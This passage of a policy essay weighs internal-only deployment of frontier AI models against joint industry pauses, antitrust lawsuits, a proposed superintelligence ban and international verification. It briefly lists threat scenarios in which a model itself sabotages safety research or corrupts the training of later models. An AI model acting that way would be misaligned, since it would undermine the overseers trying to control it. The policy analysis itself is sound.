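A company can also use a model itself and never sell it, as Anthropic has planned for Model 2. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at both companies were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

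Keeping a model internal removes some risks. A criminal with a stolen credit card can't subscribe to it, and the company can switch off every copy if its security holds. The company also has fewer users to monitor and can identify all of them. This is valuable when the main danger is misuse by the public.

Withholding a release is much less useful when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's pauses are evidence of this, because they followed incidents involving models that were still being tested, before any release. Testers may also switch off controls to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI did, so a model can be more dangerous inside the company than it would be as a finished product. Several of the pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's August risk report, such as sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training of later models, don't require a release either.

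Internal use can even increase the risk if the company uses the model to speed up its own research. Customers and independent researchers would be unable to find the model's faults, and competitors and governments might not know how capable it was. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring risk reports to cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones, though Anthropic decides which models those are.

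An internal-only rule is therefore a sensible control against misuse, but the company still needs a safety case for internal use. Keeping a dangerous model from customers does little to restrain the model itself if it has broad access to the company's research systems.

### Shared and legal restraint

If competition discourages each company from stopping alone, the obvious remedy is to stop together. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, according to Condon. The frontier companies also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios considers "pacing" a blander term, and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI's policy paper proposes combining joint action by companies with government measures that change the companies' incentives and make monitoring easier. OpenAI promised to offer concrete proposals on pacing later.

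A joint pause could be illegal. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

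The subscribers' suspicion is plausible. Companies that agree to delay new products can also keep prices up and gain time to fend off smaller rivals, and they could describe the delay as a safety measure. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could, for instance, allow companies to share test results and agree on conditions for stopping, but forbid them from discussing prices.

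A law would avoid the need for an agreement between companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far beyond human ability and systems that have certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

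That objection is about where the law draws the line, which is hard to decide for any ban. Lawmakers who define the precursors broadly will prohibit useful systems that pose little danger, but if the definition is narrow, a developer could stay just below the line on the official tests. Developers already struggle to tell whether a model has crossed their own thresholds. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. It would leave many ordinary uses alone, but regulators would still have to decide how much of a company's research AI may do.

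The other main objection is that a national law doesn't bind foreign developers. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he rejected "putting on brakes" because he wanted to preserve the American lead over China. This is Anthropic's argument about competitors applied to countries, and it has the same weakness. If the Chinese government reasons the same way, neither country will slow down, even if both would rather slow down than race.

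Countries or companies could sign an agreement that takes effect only once enough of them have joined, so that nobody has to go first. Members would still need to detect cheating. They could count large data centres or place inspectors inside companies, but a developer might conceal a training run or improve its existing models without a large one. Less reliable inspections would let a cheat gain a larger lead before anyone noticed, which would make a cautious government less willing to sign.
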